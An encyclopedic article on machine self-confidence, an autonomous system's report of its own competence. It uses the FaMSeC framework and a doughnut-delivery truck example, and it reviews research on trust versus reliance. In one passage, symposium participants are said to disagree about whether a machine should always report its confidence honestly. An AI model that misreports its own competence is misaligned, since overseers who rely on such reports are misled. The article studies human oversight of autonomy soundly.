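# Machine self-confidence and algorithmic assurances of competence

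## What machine self-confidence is and which decision it serves

Machine self-confidence is an autonomous system's own estimate of how well it can do an assigned task, judged against a stated standard. Software computes the estimate before or during the task and gives it to a person as a competence report, in the form of a number, a label or a sentence. Such a report is one kind of algorithmic assurance, a term that Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use for properties and behaviours that designers program into a system so that people trust and use it appropriately. Researchers in robotics, aerospace engineering and human factors developed the idea of machine self-confidence around 2015. Its most developed form, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), comes mainly from the University of Colorado Boulder.

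The person who receives the report uses it to make a decision. For example, an operator supervising an autonomous aircraft from a ground station can approve a survey flight planned by the aircraft's software, cancel it, or take over and fly by hand. She cannot see the aircraft and, like the supervisors considered in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, must work from complex sensor and telemetry data. The flight plan shows where the aircraft will go, but not that the forecast wind is near the limit of what the planner can handle or that the battery will probably run out over the last two fields. A report of low confidence in covering the whole area on one charge would give her a reason to reduce the area, wait for calmer air, or fly the last leg herself.

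An operator would need less help judging a human pilot, because people can often judge one another's abilities well enough from small samples of behaviour. Someone who lands well in a crosswind, for example, can probably manage a calm day. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that this inference fails for autonomous systems, which succeed and fail in ways that people do not. Engineers can verify a design in advance, but their proofs rarely mean much to a non-expert during an operation. In an earlier paper, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), the same group proposes that the system assess its own competence, because judging competence at run time is too complex and burdensome for the user.

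### Trust, reliance and two ways to get reliance wrong

Describing the purpose of a competence report as "increasing trust" confuses trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is behaviour. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance includes delegating a task, following advice or leaving the autopilot on. Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes influence intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their intentions. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching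 it on takes more effort than it saves.

Researchers have often used the word "trust" for both people's attitude towards a machine and their reliance on it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments on explanations. In the first, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, counted how often they went along with the machine's prediction, and concluded that highlighting the relevant words raised trust. In the second, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people how a university admissions algorithm worked, measured trust with a questionnaire, and found no effect. The results look contradictory only because both teams called what they measured "trust". Scharowski and colleagues also cite work by Mary Dzindolet and others in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them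 equally. Israelsen and Ahmed's survey concludes that designers should aim assurances at what users do, since stated trust can rise without a change in behaviour.

People can rely on automation too much or too little, so more reliance is no better a goal than more trust. Parasuraman and Riley gave these two errors their standard names in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the automation or to accept its errors. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms are a common cause. They also used "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with it. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not intervene as it flew their Airbus A320 into the ground. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24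 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

People can make either error with the same kind of aid. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe experiments in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for three quarters of a second each, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, they first saw the result from a "contrast detector", which was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The students knew the figure. They erred on 27 per cent of the slides where the detector was wrong and 13 per cent of those where it was right, whatever its reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted this as more misuse than disuse. The gap is weaker evidence of misuse than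 it looks, because if the detector's mistakes fell on slides of ordinary difficulty, anyone who gave its result even a little sensible weight would err more often when it was wrong.

In the companion experiments, the students committed to an answer before they saw the detector's verdict. At the end they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons on ten randomly drawn slides. Among those who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81 per cent still chose their own answers. That is disuse on almost any reading, and it earned them fewer coupons. The experiments differed in more than the order of presentation, since one looked at judgements slide by slide and the other at a single choice about the whole set, so the comparison cannot show that timing alone reverses the error. The result does show that telling people plainly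 about a detector's good track record may not persuade them to rely on it. The detector also did not indicate which of its verdicts were less reliable. A competence report is meant to supply that information, so that the user can delegate easy jobs and keep hard ones. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability in this way.

### The delivery truck and how it plans

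The Colorado group illustrates its methods with a deliberately simple problem. An autonomous truck delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the cargo if it catches the truck. Roadside sensors give clues to the gang's position. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay where it is. A human dispatcher, who doesn't know the software in detail and can't steer the truck, decides before the run starts whether to let it proceed or abort it. The example is based on a military scenario in the 2018 paper, in which an unmanned vehicle leads a convoy away from a pursuer.

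To plan its route the truck uses a Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard mathematical description of making a series of choices when the results are partly random. An MDP has these parts:

- a set of states $S$; for the truck, a state is the truck's position together with the gang's;
- a set of actions $A$, here the five moves;
- a transition model $T$, which gives the probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of landing in each possible next state after a given action in the current one;
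- a reward model $R$, which assigns a number $r_t$ to each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into $T$, that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The truck's problem fits this assumption if the sensors always locate the gang exactly. If the sensors leave the gang's position uncertain, the planner has to work with probabilities over its possible positions, which requires a harder, partially observable model. Israelsen and colleagues consider only the simpler case.

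A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Following a policy from state $s$ produces a total reward

$$U(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

which varies from run to run because the gang's movements do. The value of the state, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[U(s)]$, is the average of that total over all the ways the run could go, and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the one that makes this average as large as possible.

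In the 2024 paper, the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 if it arrives. Suppose there are two routes, and leave discounting aside. The slow route takes eight steps and is safe, so it always scores 1,000 − 800 = 200. The fast route takes four steps. On four runs in five the truck arrives and scores 600, and on the fifth the gang catches it at the end and it scores −1,400, so the average is also 200. A planner that maximises expected value has no reason to prefer either route, but a dispatcher with a shop to supply very likely would prefer one.

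The reward values also reflect the designer's preferences. The 2018 convoy scenario subtracted only one point per step. With that penalty, the slow route is worth 992 and the fast one 596, so the same planner on the same roads would always take the slow route. Israelsen and colleagues call their reward values arbitrary and chosen for illustration, and a designer can tune them to make the truck take more or less risk.

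### Why the plan is only approximate

An algorithm called value iteration is mathematically guaranteed to find the optimal policy. It goes through every action in every state, updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, and repeats until the values stabilize. Covering every state and action can take a lot of computation. A network of 100 junctions has 10,000 combinations of truck and gang positions, and with five possible moves in each, the algorithm has to update 50,000 state-action pairs on every pass. A second gang would raise that to five million.

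Robots that have to act within seconds therefore use approximate planners, and Monte Carlo tree search is among the most popular. It starts from the present state and considers only states the truck could reach from there. The program simulates a run into the future, drawing the gang's moves at random from the transition model, and records the total reward. It repeats this many times, storing the results in a tree of moves and consequences and running more simulations on the branches that have done well so far. When time runs out, the truck takes the move that looks best. More simulations generally bring the choice closer to the optimum. With few simulations, the search may never try the sequence in which the gang cuts off the only road out, and the plan it returns won't show that this sequence was missed.

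Approximation of this sort is one symptom of what the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality, which means that real decision-makers have limited information, computing power and means of carrying out their decisions. Israelsen and colleagues stress that this applies to designers too. The truck's designers allowed for some influences on its performance, such as the gang's usual habits, and overlooked others, perhaps the effect of unusual weather on the roadside sensors. The truck should perform about as well as they intended while their assumptions hold, but it may not once one of those assumptions fails.

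Some researchers have responded by building systems that list the assumptions and check each one during operation. Israelsen and colleagues see several difficulties with this. A sophisticated system rests on so many assumptions that checking them all could take more computing than the planning itself, and nobody can say beforehand which ones will matter. A broken assumption may also change the odds of success without determining the outcome, as when the truck gets through on a bad plan because the gang's motorcycles have broken down. They instead look at the consequences of all the assumptions together, by comparing what the system predicts or achieves with what somebody requires of it.

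### Competence for whom, where and by what standard

Under that approach, Israelsen and colleagues define competence through four elements, so it has no meaning for a piece of software alone. The agent $\mathcal{A}$ consists of the algorithms, models and data that make the decisions, along with their approximations. The context $C$ is everything the agent has to work in, including the road network, the weather and the truck's own hardware. The outcomes $O$ are the results people care about, such as delivery time, interceptions, crushed doughnuts and courtesy to other drivers. The competence standard $\Sigma$ is what counts as good enough. An indicator function $I(O \mid C, \mathcal{A}, \Sigma)$ compares the outcomes with the standard, and its result is stronger the further the outcomes exceed the standard.

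A change in any one element can change the verdict. Loading bread or medical supplies instead of doughnuts doesn't change the difficulty of the truck's task, but a new demand to save fuel or avoid potholes may exceed the truck's competence on the same roads if the designers never planned for it. The standard can come from a dispatcher, the bakery's owner, a systems engineer or a city official, and they may disagree. The two routes discussed earlier are each worth 200 points, but a dispatcher who will accept at most one theft in ten runs should approve the slow route and refuse the fast one. A dispatcher who needs the doughnuts within five steps and can accept losing an occasional load should do the opposite. Because both routes score the same on the planner's own objective, the standard has to come from outside the planner.

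A competence report is hard to interpret if it doesn't state the standard for success. "High confidence" can mean that the truck will almost certainly arrive on time, or that someone set an easy target. Israelsen and colleagues give an example that is specific enough to act on: the truck can avoid the gang over a range of 80 kilometres, with 200 kilograms of doughnuts, at no more than 50 kilometres an hour, while the sensors stay between 0 and 30 degrees Celsius.

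They also separate outcomes, such as whether the truck arrives within the time limit, from process, such as whether its planner searched well enough or used a believable model of the gang. Both matter to the dispatcher's choice, because a good predicted outcome deserves less weight when it comes from a poor process.

### How self-confidence differs from a probability and from an explanation

If the truck's planner already simulates thousands of runs, it can count how many end in a safe delivery. Self-confidence is meant to cover more than that percentage. When AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence research, announced a symposium on self-confidence in autonomous systems for November 2015, the organisers wrote that self-confidence "goes above and beyond mere assessment of probabilities" for outcomes that the system has modelled. They defined it as a summary of how robustly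 the system can reach its goals despite uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and ability to act. Israelsen and colleagues adopted nearly the same definition in 2018.

Suppose two trucks each compute an 80 per cent chance of delivery. The first has an up-to-date model of the gang and has run 50,000 simulations. The second uses last year's model and has run 50. Each figure may be a fair summary of what that truck's model predicts, but the dispatcher has much better grounds for acting on the first. Self-confidence is also supposed to cover the quality of the model and the search, which the percentage leaves out.

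In principle, a probability should already include these doubts. If the gang may have changed its habits, the planner should average over the habits it might now have and adjust the 80 per cent accordingly. Engineers can do this for some sources of uncertainty, but not for influences the designers never thought of, because the model contains no alternatives to average over. Even a probability that included all of them would not show the dispatcher how to improve the odds. Sending the truck by daylight may help if the roads are dangerous, and letting the planner run for another minute may help if the search was too short. This is the main argument for splitting self-confidence into factors, and it holds even if an ideal reasoner would need only the probability.

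*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) compares machine self-confidence to the error estimates of a Kalman filter, an algorithm used in navigation. The filter estimates a quantity such as a vehicle's position from noisy measurements and computes how large its error is likely to be. Engineers check these error estimates against simulations and real sensor data, and can rely on them when the filter is correctly tuned. They could rely on a planner's self-confidence in the same way if it were sound. But self-confidence could also mislead, just as a badly tuned filter can compute a small error while its estimate drifts away from the truth.

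An explanation of a machine's decision can be true and clear without settling whether the machine should have been given the task. It might tell the dispatcher that the truck turned left at the third junction because a sensor had picked up motorcycles on the right, but not whether the truck should have gone out at all. Israelsen and colleagues observe that methods for explaining decisions usually assume the system is capable of the task, and so leave open whether anyone should have assigned it. A supervisor who delegates has to answer that question first. Israelsen and Ahmed's survey adopts the researcher Christopher Miller's view that a user who must follow every step of the machine's reasoning has gained little by handing over the work, so she chiefly needs to know whether the machine can do the job as she intends. Explanations of how and why become useful afterwards, when the answer is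 doubtful and she wants to look further.

### From hand-coded judgements to computed factors

The term goes back to work that Andrew Hutchins, Mary Cummings and two colleagues published in 2015. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) summarises their scheme, which covered a system's work from sensing through optimisation and verification to action. A display panel showed the resulting self-confidence to an operator. The judgements came from human experts, who evaluated particular capabilities of the system and encoded by hand where and when each might fail.

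The symposium that November brought together people from artificial intelligence, human factors, aerospace and military systems. In *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports*, Ahmed, Bello and colleagues (2016) write that participants agreed self-confidence could be a useful shortcut to trust and coordination, but disagreed about whether a machine should always report it honestly. They add that the contributions had "barely begun to scratch the surface". One contribution, by Ugur Kuter and Christopher Miller, used software to search for events that could make a plan fail and then test whether the plan could be repaired. Israelsen and colleagues noted in 2018 that this method relies on a fixed body of knowledge and so suits only well-understood settings.

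Hand-coding has a similar limit, because the experts must assign a value in advance to every situation the system could meet. In 2016 Matthew Aitken, working with Nisar Ahmed and others at Colorado, proposed computing the assessment automatically from five factors, using information the system already produces when it sets up and solves its task. With this approach, which was the start of FaMSeC, experts no longer had to foresee each scenario, but the assessment now drew on the same models and data as the plan it was meant to judge.

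## Choosing the kind of assurance to give

The designers of the delivery truck could help the dispatcher in many ways besides computing a self-confidence report, such as making the truck more cautious, showing its sensor readings on a screen, or having it explain each turn. Israelsen and Ahmed count all of these as assurances. A warning that the truck will probably fail is also an assurance, because assurances can lower trust as well as raise it.

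### Hard and soft assurances

Engineers who verify and certify systems use the word "assurance" more narrowly, to mean structured evidence about whether a system meets its specification. Israelsen and Ahmed call this a hard assurance. For example, a formal proof that the truck's controller never exceeds a speed limit helps a certifying authority decide whether the truck qualifies for use, but few dispatchers could read the proof or use it to adjust their trust during a shift. A soft assurance is meant to affect the user's trust and behavior. Israelsen and Ahmed's taxonomy covers only soft assurances.

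The two kinds of assurance differ in audience and purpose, so one system can supply both. Israelsen and Ahmed's main example is a system by Vasumathi Raman and colleagues, in which a non-expert describes a robot's task in structured everyday language. If the specification is valid, the software builds a controller that provably satisfies it. If not, it explains which requirements conflict or are impossible to meet, and the user can act on that explanation.

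The first version of the survey did not make this distinction. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, claimed that verification, certification, interpretability and explanation all have the same aim of getting a user to trust a system to operate in a certain way and to behave accordingly. The later distinction is more useful to a designer, because a proof that satisfies the certifier doesn't help a dispatcher who never sees it.

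### Seven classes, from integral to supplemental

Israelsen and Ahmed arrange soft assurances by how much removing them would affect the system. Removing an integral assurance would greatly affect how the system functions, while removing a supplemental one would leave its performance unchanged. The list below gives their seven classes, from most to least integral. Their examples come from the convoy scenario that the delivery truck example is based on, and they need little change to fit the truck.

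- Value alignment means making the system's objective match the user's. If $U_H(a,s)$ is the value to the user of action $a$ in state $s$, and $U_A(a,s)$ is the value the system assigns, the goal is $\arg\max_a U_A(a,s) = \arg\max_a U_H(a,s)$, so that both favour the same action. The truck's driving is then the assurance. A dispatcher used to older, riskier trucks sees that one trained to avoid disastrous actions handles dangerous junctions with more care.
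- Interpretable models and processes are decision methods that people can read directly. When the truck makes an unexpected turn, the dispatcher looks up the branch of its decision tree that produced the turn.
- Human-like behaviour borrows gestures, manners and social cues from people. The truck edges towards one road before taking another, which signals that some limitation ruled out the first.
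- User interaction gives a person part of the sensing or planning. The truck asks the dispatcher for the gang's last known position and combines her answer with its sensor data.
- Self-assessment informs the user about the limits of the system's abilities. Before entering an unfamiliar road network, the truck compares it with networks it has handled before and reports high confidence in its planner.
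- Information visualisation turns data from the task into a display. A panel shows how far today's weather is likely to degrade the sensors, and what that would do to the delivery.
- User assessment leaves the user to draw her own conclusions from raw data or from watching the system work. The speedometer shows a high speed while the truck's position on the map stays the same, so a trained dispatcher concludes that its wheels are spinning.

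A designer has to plan for integral assurances from the start, but can add supplemental ones, such as a speedometer display, to a finished truck. Israelsen and Ahmed also expect integral assurances to come close to guaranteeing the intended effect on users, and supplemental ones only to encourage it. Their claim about integral assurances seems too strong because, as Israelsen noted in 2017, no change in a person's trust can force her to act. Safer training changes how the truck drives, but a dispatcher who has not noticed the improvement can still refuse to send it.

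User assessment is the easiest class of assurance to build, but it relies most on the user. It works only if she can form a good enough mental picture of the system unaided, other users would draw similar conclusions, and neither competing information nor ordinary cognitive biases mislead her. Israelsen and Ahmed think these assumptions are reasonable for trained military or factory staff but doubtful for consumers. Competing information can come from features that nobody designed as assurances. For example, an operator may distrust a capable robot because it has old tyres, whatever its planner reports.

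The timing of the decision also matters, and the spectrum does not capture it. The supervisor in the convoy scenario can intervene during the run, so a gesture at a junction or an odd speedometer reading is useful to him. The truck's dispatcher decides before the run starts. Cautious driving can influence whether she approves the next delivery, but for this one she needs an assurance available in advance, such as a readable policy, a display of predicted outcomes or a self-assessment. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that no single assurance works best in every situation.

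### Sources, targets and users

An assurance also has a source, which is the capability it concerns (such as perception, planning, learning or movement), and a target, which is the dimension of trust it is meant to affect. Israelsen and Ahmed concentrate on three targets: competence, predictability, and "situational normality", or whether the present circumstances are ordinary for the system. If a robot arm reaches in a way that reveals its goal, they would label that motion a "motion-predictability" assurance. The labels help designers find gaps. For example, a truck might have good assurances about its planning but none to show that today's roads differ from the ones it learned on. Israelsen and Ahmed acknowledge that capabilities overlap, as do dimensions of trust, so some assurances will fit several labels.

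A component assurance describes one capability, or one aspect of it, as when a classifier displays its confidence in a label. A composite assurance combines several components into one message. Israelsen and Ahmed's main example of a composite is machine self-confidence, because it merges several factors into something a novice can read. They leave open whether a composite's effect on users equals the sum of its parts' effects.

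Israelsen and Ahmed also distinguish "telling" from "tutoring". A telling assurance is the same for every user, while a tutoring assurance adapts to the user's experience and helps her learn when to rely on the system. With tutoring, a truck might give a new dispatcher a full breakdown of each forecast and show an experienced one only the unusual cases. In 2018 they knew of no research on this kind of tutoring.

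*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that adjusts to users' trust in an AI system while they are using it. This requires estimates of the user's trust and of how much trust the system deserves. For the second estimate, the testbed used a benchmark score, which measures general capability rather than capability at the user's task. Because of this mismatch, it classed the user as under-trusting at the start of every session, before the first exchange. A task-specific competence report would be a better measure for a tutoring system, provided the report was accurate.

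### What a confidence report, an explanation and a proof can tell the dispatcher

In this scheme, the truck's self-confidence report is a composite self-assessment, mainly of the competence of the truck's planning. It counts as telling unless designers adapt it to each user. The dispatcher can use it before departure to judge whether the run is likely to meet her standard, but not to learn why the truck will turn left at the third junction. If the report is a single number, she also cannot see which factor lowered it. High confidence does not mean that the truck will obey every rule, either. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a high task success rate does not establish that a robot complies with every constraint on a particular run. A truck that nearly always delivers on time might do so by speeding past a school, and the report would not reveal this unless the standard included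 speed.

Israelsen and Ahmed also class explanations of actions as self-assessment, separate from interpretable models. A decision tree is interpretable because it is the process that makes the decision. Software produces an explanation afterwards by simplifying a process too complex to read, and the result may not match what happened. An explanation that identifies the sensor that caused a turn could still help a dispatcher who knows that sensor is faulty, but it wouldn't show whether the truck can complete the delivery.

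A formal safety proof is a hard assurance. Israelsen and Ahmed nevertheless discuss the methods behind it under value alignment, because engineers can use them to build a controller that meets a user's specification. A proof covers every case its model allows, including rare ones that a few thousand simulated runs might miss. It could show that the truck never enters a road where a sensor has just detected the gang. But the truck could satisfy that rule by staying in the depot, so the dispatcher still needs to know its chances of delivering.

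Engineers can also prove bounds on probabilities, for example that the gang will catch the truck on at most one run in ten. Such a bound holds only if the model of the gang's movements is right. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* stresses this dependence for symbolic reasoning in general, and Israelsen and colleagues object that formal methods need strong assumptions about the task and the system, which break down under uncertainty. Their own method, FaMSeC, faces much the same objection, because a confidence report computed from simulated runs uses the same kind of model. However, it adds factors meant to show when the model or the planner has become unreliable. They leave the relationship between FaMSeC and formal certification to future work.

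### Calibrating behaviour instead of felt trust

Designers need to know whether the assurance they choose is working. Many researchers aim to calibrate trust, which means matching it to what the system can do. Israelsen and Ahmed prefer to calibrate behaviour, partly because it is easier to measure. An observer can count how often a dispatcher approves a run, but trust has several dimensions and can be measured only indirectly, through behaviour or through ratings that people give inconsistently.

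They also cite evidence that reported trust and actual reliance can diverge. By their account, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that feedback about an aid's performance tended to raise the trust people reported without a matching change in what they did. A designer who looked only at the ratings would have judged the feedback a success. But in the same research, explaining to participants why the aid might make mistakes increased both their trust and their reliance, which complicates the argument.

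Later work mostly supports the divergence between trust and dependence. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found a low average correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it. In experiments that varied an aid's reliability, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. But a weak correlation across people does not rule out a stronger link within each person. For example, two dispatchers may use a rating scale differently, and each may still approve more runs as her own trust grows.

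Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that people's behaviour towards an automated aid changed over time while their trust ratings did not. They analysed data from 80 online participants, who judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's verdict, and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 per cent (chance) to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group. When participants had first disagreed with the aid, they switched to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. These two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant alone. They were also small for such a large change in accuracy,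 at about two percentage points up and three down per block of 50 trials. Behaviour tracked the aid's reliability better than the ratings did, but it was still poorly calibrated.

Reliance also seems to depend on the task and the workload. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators perform four simulated tasks at once, each with automation available. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their stated trust after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. They delegated more in some tasks than in others, and when their workload was high they more often followed prompts to switch the automation on. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of trust, but the effect of workload was clear.

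Trust and behaviour sometimes change together. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulated self-driving car. The first drive was in sunshine. On the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly, and half the drivers' pay was apparently at stake. The drivers reported less trust, took over more often and watched the road more. Because the risky drive always came second, some of the change could be an effect of order, and the rain and swerving could have affected trust and behaviour separately. On a third drive, the automation failed briefly. The drivers' monitoring rose and fell with the failure, while their trust dropped at once and took longer to recover.

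This evidence favours judging an assurance by what people do, but counting how often they rely on a system is not enough. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting how often users follow the AI. A dispatcher who approved every run would score highly on that count but be wrong whenever the truck could not do the run. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which studies the explanations language models give of their reasoning, uses a better test by looking for cases where people both miss an error and rely heavily on the output. The equivalent test for the truck is whether the dispatcher approves the runs that are likely to meet her standard and refuses the others.

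Trust ratings still help show why behaviour goes wrong. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) defends measuring and calibrating trust itself, arguing that misplaced trust often underlies misuse and disuse. When misplaced trust is the cause, a more informative competence report may correct it. But if the dispatcher doubts the truck and approves it anyway because she has twenty other vehicles to manage, she needs a lighter workload more than a better report.

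## Dividing competence into five factors

A delivery can go wrong at several points between the dispatcher's order and the truck's arrival, and FaMSeC assigns a separate factor to each. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes the sequence for a robot under remote supervision. The user issues a command, which the robot interprets as a task. A planning algorithm, called the solver, uses the task and the robot's world model to produce a plan, and the robot carries it out.

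Suppose the dispatcher types an order to take the doughnuts to the harbour by nine o'clock and stay clear of the gang. The software that translates her words into rewards and penalties may set the penalty for delay too low. The world model may be outdated, describing how the gang behaved last year. The planner may run out of time before it finds the safest route. Even with the right objective, an accurate model and the best possible plan, the truck will probably fail if the gang occupies the only bridge. The truck may also have failed on these roads before, for a reason its designers left out of the model.

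The five factors cover these problems in the same order. Israelsen and colleagues define each factor by a question and give it a standard of its own:

- Intent alignment: did the system understand what the user wanted and translate it into the right task? The standard could be how closely the system's ranking of possible runs matches the user's.
- Model quality: are the system's models a good enough stand-in for the real world? The standard is a threshold for how well predictions must fit observations.
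- Solver quality: are the planner's approximations good enough for this task and this model? The standard is a minimum quality of solution, like the error tolerance at which a numerical routine stops.
- Outcome assessment: over the whole range of ways the run could go, does the plan lead to results the user would accept? The standard is a range of acceptable results, such as delivery times.
- Past experience: what can the system learn about its chances from earlier attempts at this task or similar ones? The standard sets how much that record should count.

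Outcome assessment covers what the system can achieve, and the other four factors cover how it does so. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues explained the difference between outcome assessment and solver quality with the example of an athlete. An able athlete may be so far behind that she has almost no chance of winning, which corresponds to high solver quality and a poor outcome assessment. A weak athlete may be too naive to judge her chances, so her own forecast is unreliable.

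The factors overlap, and designers could add others. Perception is the most obvious gap. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes the system's sensing is reliable. A truck whose roadside sensors miss half the motorcycles could therefore start its first run without any factor reflecting the fault.

Names and symbols differ between papers. The 2018 and 2022 papers use $x$ with a subscript for Aitken's original factors. In 2024 Israelsen and colleagues replaced $x$ with $I$, for "indicator", a letter that had previously stood for intent. Conlon and colleagues use abbreviations. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025) names only three factors.

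| Factor | 2018 and 2022 | 2024, as indicators | 2024, as abbreviations | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | $x_I$, interpretation of user intent and task | $I_A$, alignment with user intent | ITA, interpretation of task | none |
| Model quality | $x_M$, model and data validity | $I_M$, model and data validity | MQA, model quality | model validity |
| Solver quality | $x_Q$, solver quality | $I_S$, solver quality | SQA, solver quality | solver quality |
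| Outcome assessment | $x_O$, expected outcome assessment | $I_O$, expected outcome assessment | GOA, generalized outcome | outcome assessment |
| Past experience | $x_P$, past history and experiences | $I_H$, historical performance and experience | PEA, past experience | none |

### Five changes to a delivery

Israelsen and colleagues vary the delivery problem in five ways and state which factors should rise or fall in each case. A run succeeds if the truck arrives within the time limit and the gang does not catch it. The truck records its runs but does not revise its model afterward. A designer can use these thought experiments to check whether an implementation behaves sensibly.

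In one scenario, the truck attempts the delivery for the first time, and its rewards match the dispatcher's preferences exactly. Intent alignment should be high, but past experience should be low because no run has yet shown that the truck performs as its model predicts.

In another case, the truck has already done badly on the same roads, and the dispatcher changes her instructions to compensate. The past experience factor should be low because of those failures. Intent alignment should also fall, since the software may mistranslate the new instructions.

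The 2018 paper's version of these two scenarios used a scale from −1 to +1. Past experience was 0 for the untried truck and below 0 for the one that had failed, whereas the later version describes both as "lower". The numbers are more useful to a dispatcher, who would probably treat a truck with no record differently from one with a bad record.

Next, the designers divide the map and the clock into finer steps. Model quality should rise, provided the added detail is accurate, because the truck can represent more precisely where the gang might be. But solver quality may fall, because doubling the number of positions quadruples the number of truck-and-gang combinations, and the same number of simulations covers them more thinly. The truck would need more computing time to match its earlier planning.

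If the planner runs more simulations while everything else stays the same, solver quality should rise. Outcome assessment may change too, because the truck has a different, usually better plan to assess.

Finally, the dispatcher adds a stop on the way or shortens the time limit. Outcome assessment should fall because the job is harder, even though the software is as good as before. The drop should be larger the farther the stop is from the destination or the shorter the time limit.

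### Why the dependence runs one way

Even with separate factors, the dispatcher can misread a score if she looks at it alone. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a road network with several escape routes, where a truck with a good plan has favourable prospects. When the planner had to stop before converging on a settled plan, every simulated run ended with a total reward below zero. The standard was zero, so outcome assessment was −1, the lowest possible score.

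The roads were manageable, but the plan was bad. A dispatcher who saw only the −1 might conclude that the roads were too dangerous and cancel the delivery. If she also saw a low score for solver quality, she would know to let the planner run longer before deciding.

Israelsen and colleagues conclude that users can trust outcome assessment only as long as solver quality is good, while solver quality does not depend on outcome assessment. Both depend on model quality, because software computes them from simulated runs, and an outdated model of the gang distorts every run. Solver quality does not reveal this error, because it compares the planner with a stronger planner that uses the same model, and both may be excellent at avoiding the gang as it used to behave.

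The forecast depends more strictly on the model than on the planner. If the model is accurate and the software simulates the plan that the truck will follow, the forecast is correct even if the plan is poor. Israelsen and colleagues note that the −1 correctly forecast what would happen under the unconverged plan. It was misleading only as a judgement of the roads. A weak planner makes the forecast wrong when the designers compute outcome assessment from the best possible plan but the truck follows one that took less computation. A wrong model can make the forecast wrong whichever plan the truck follows.

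Intent alignment comes before all of these. Suppose the dispatcher is in a hurry, but the software sets a penalty of only one point per step, so the truck takes the safe eight-step route instead of the risky four-step one. The model is accurate, the planner has found the best plan for its rewards, and every simulated run scores far above zero. If the standard is a reward above zero, only checking intent alignment can reveal the mistake. If the dispatcher has instead set a limit of five steps, outcome assessment will reveal it too. A standard based on real results gives some protection against misunderstood instructions, but only for the wishes the user remembered to include.

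Researchers have so far handled these dependencies by assuming that the factors a score depends on are ideal. To compute outcome assessment, Aitken held the other four factors at +1, which means a perfectly understood task, a perfect model, an optimal plan and a familiar problem. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues relaxed the assumption about the plan to study solver quality, and kept the rest. Israelsen and Ahmed call outcome assessment and solver quality "downstream" factors and the ones held at ideal levels "upstream". This was a reasonable start, but it makes the resulting scores conditional. High outcome confidence therefore means that the truck should do well if it has interpreted the order correctly and its model of the gang is right.

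### Combining the factors into one report

A busy dispatcher may prefer one figure to five. Israelsen and Ahmed suggest a total score that users could break down when they wanted more detail, but they and their colleagues have not settled on a formula. In 2024 Israelsen and colleagues called the total "largely notional" and suggested simply reporting either the factors side by side as a vector or the lowest factor.

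A weighted sum is another obvious choice, but it can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose that all five factors use a scale from 0 to 1, and that a truck scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on model quality because the gang has changed its habits. With equal weights the total is

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1}{5} = 0.74 .$$

A truck that scored 0.74 on every factor would have the same total but no serious weakness. On Conlon and colleagues' verbal scale for outcome scores, 0.74 is "good confidence" and 0.1 is "very bad confidence".

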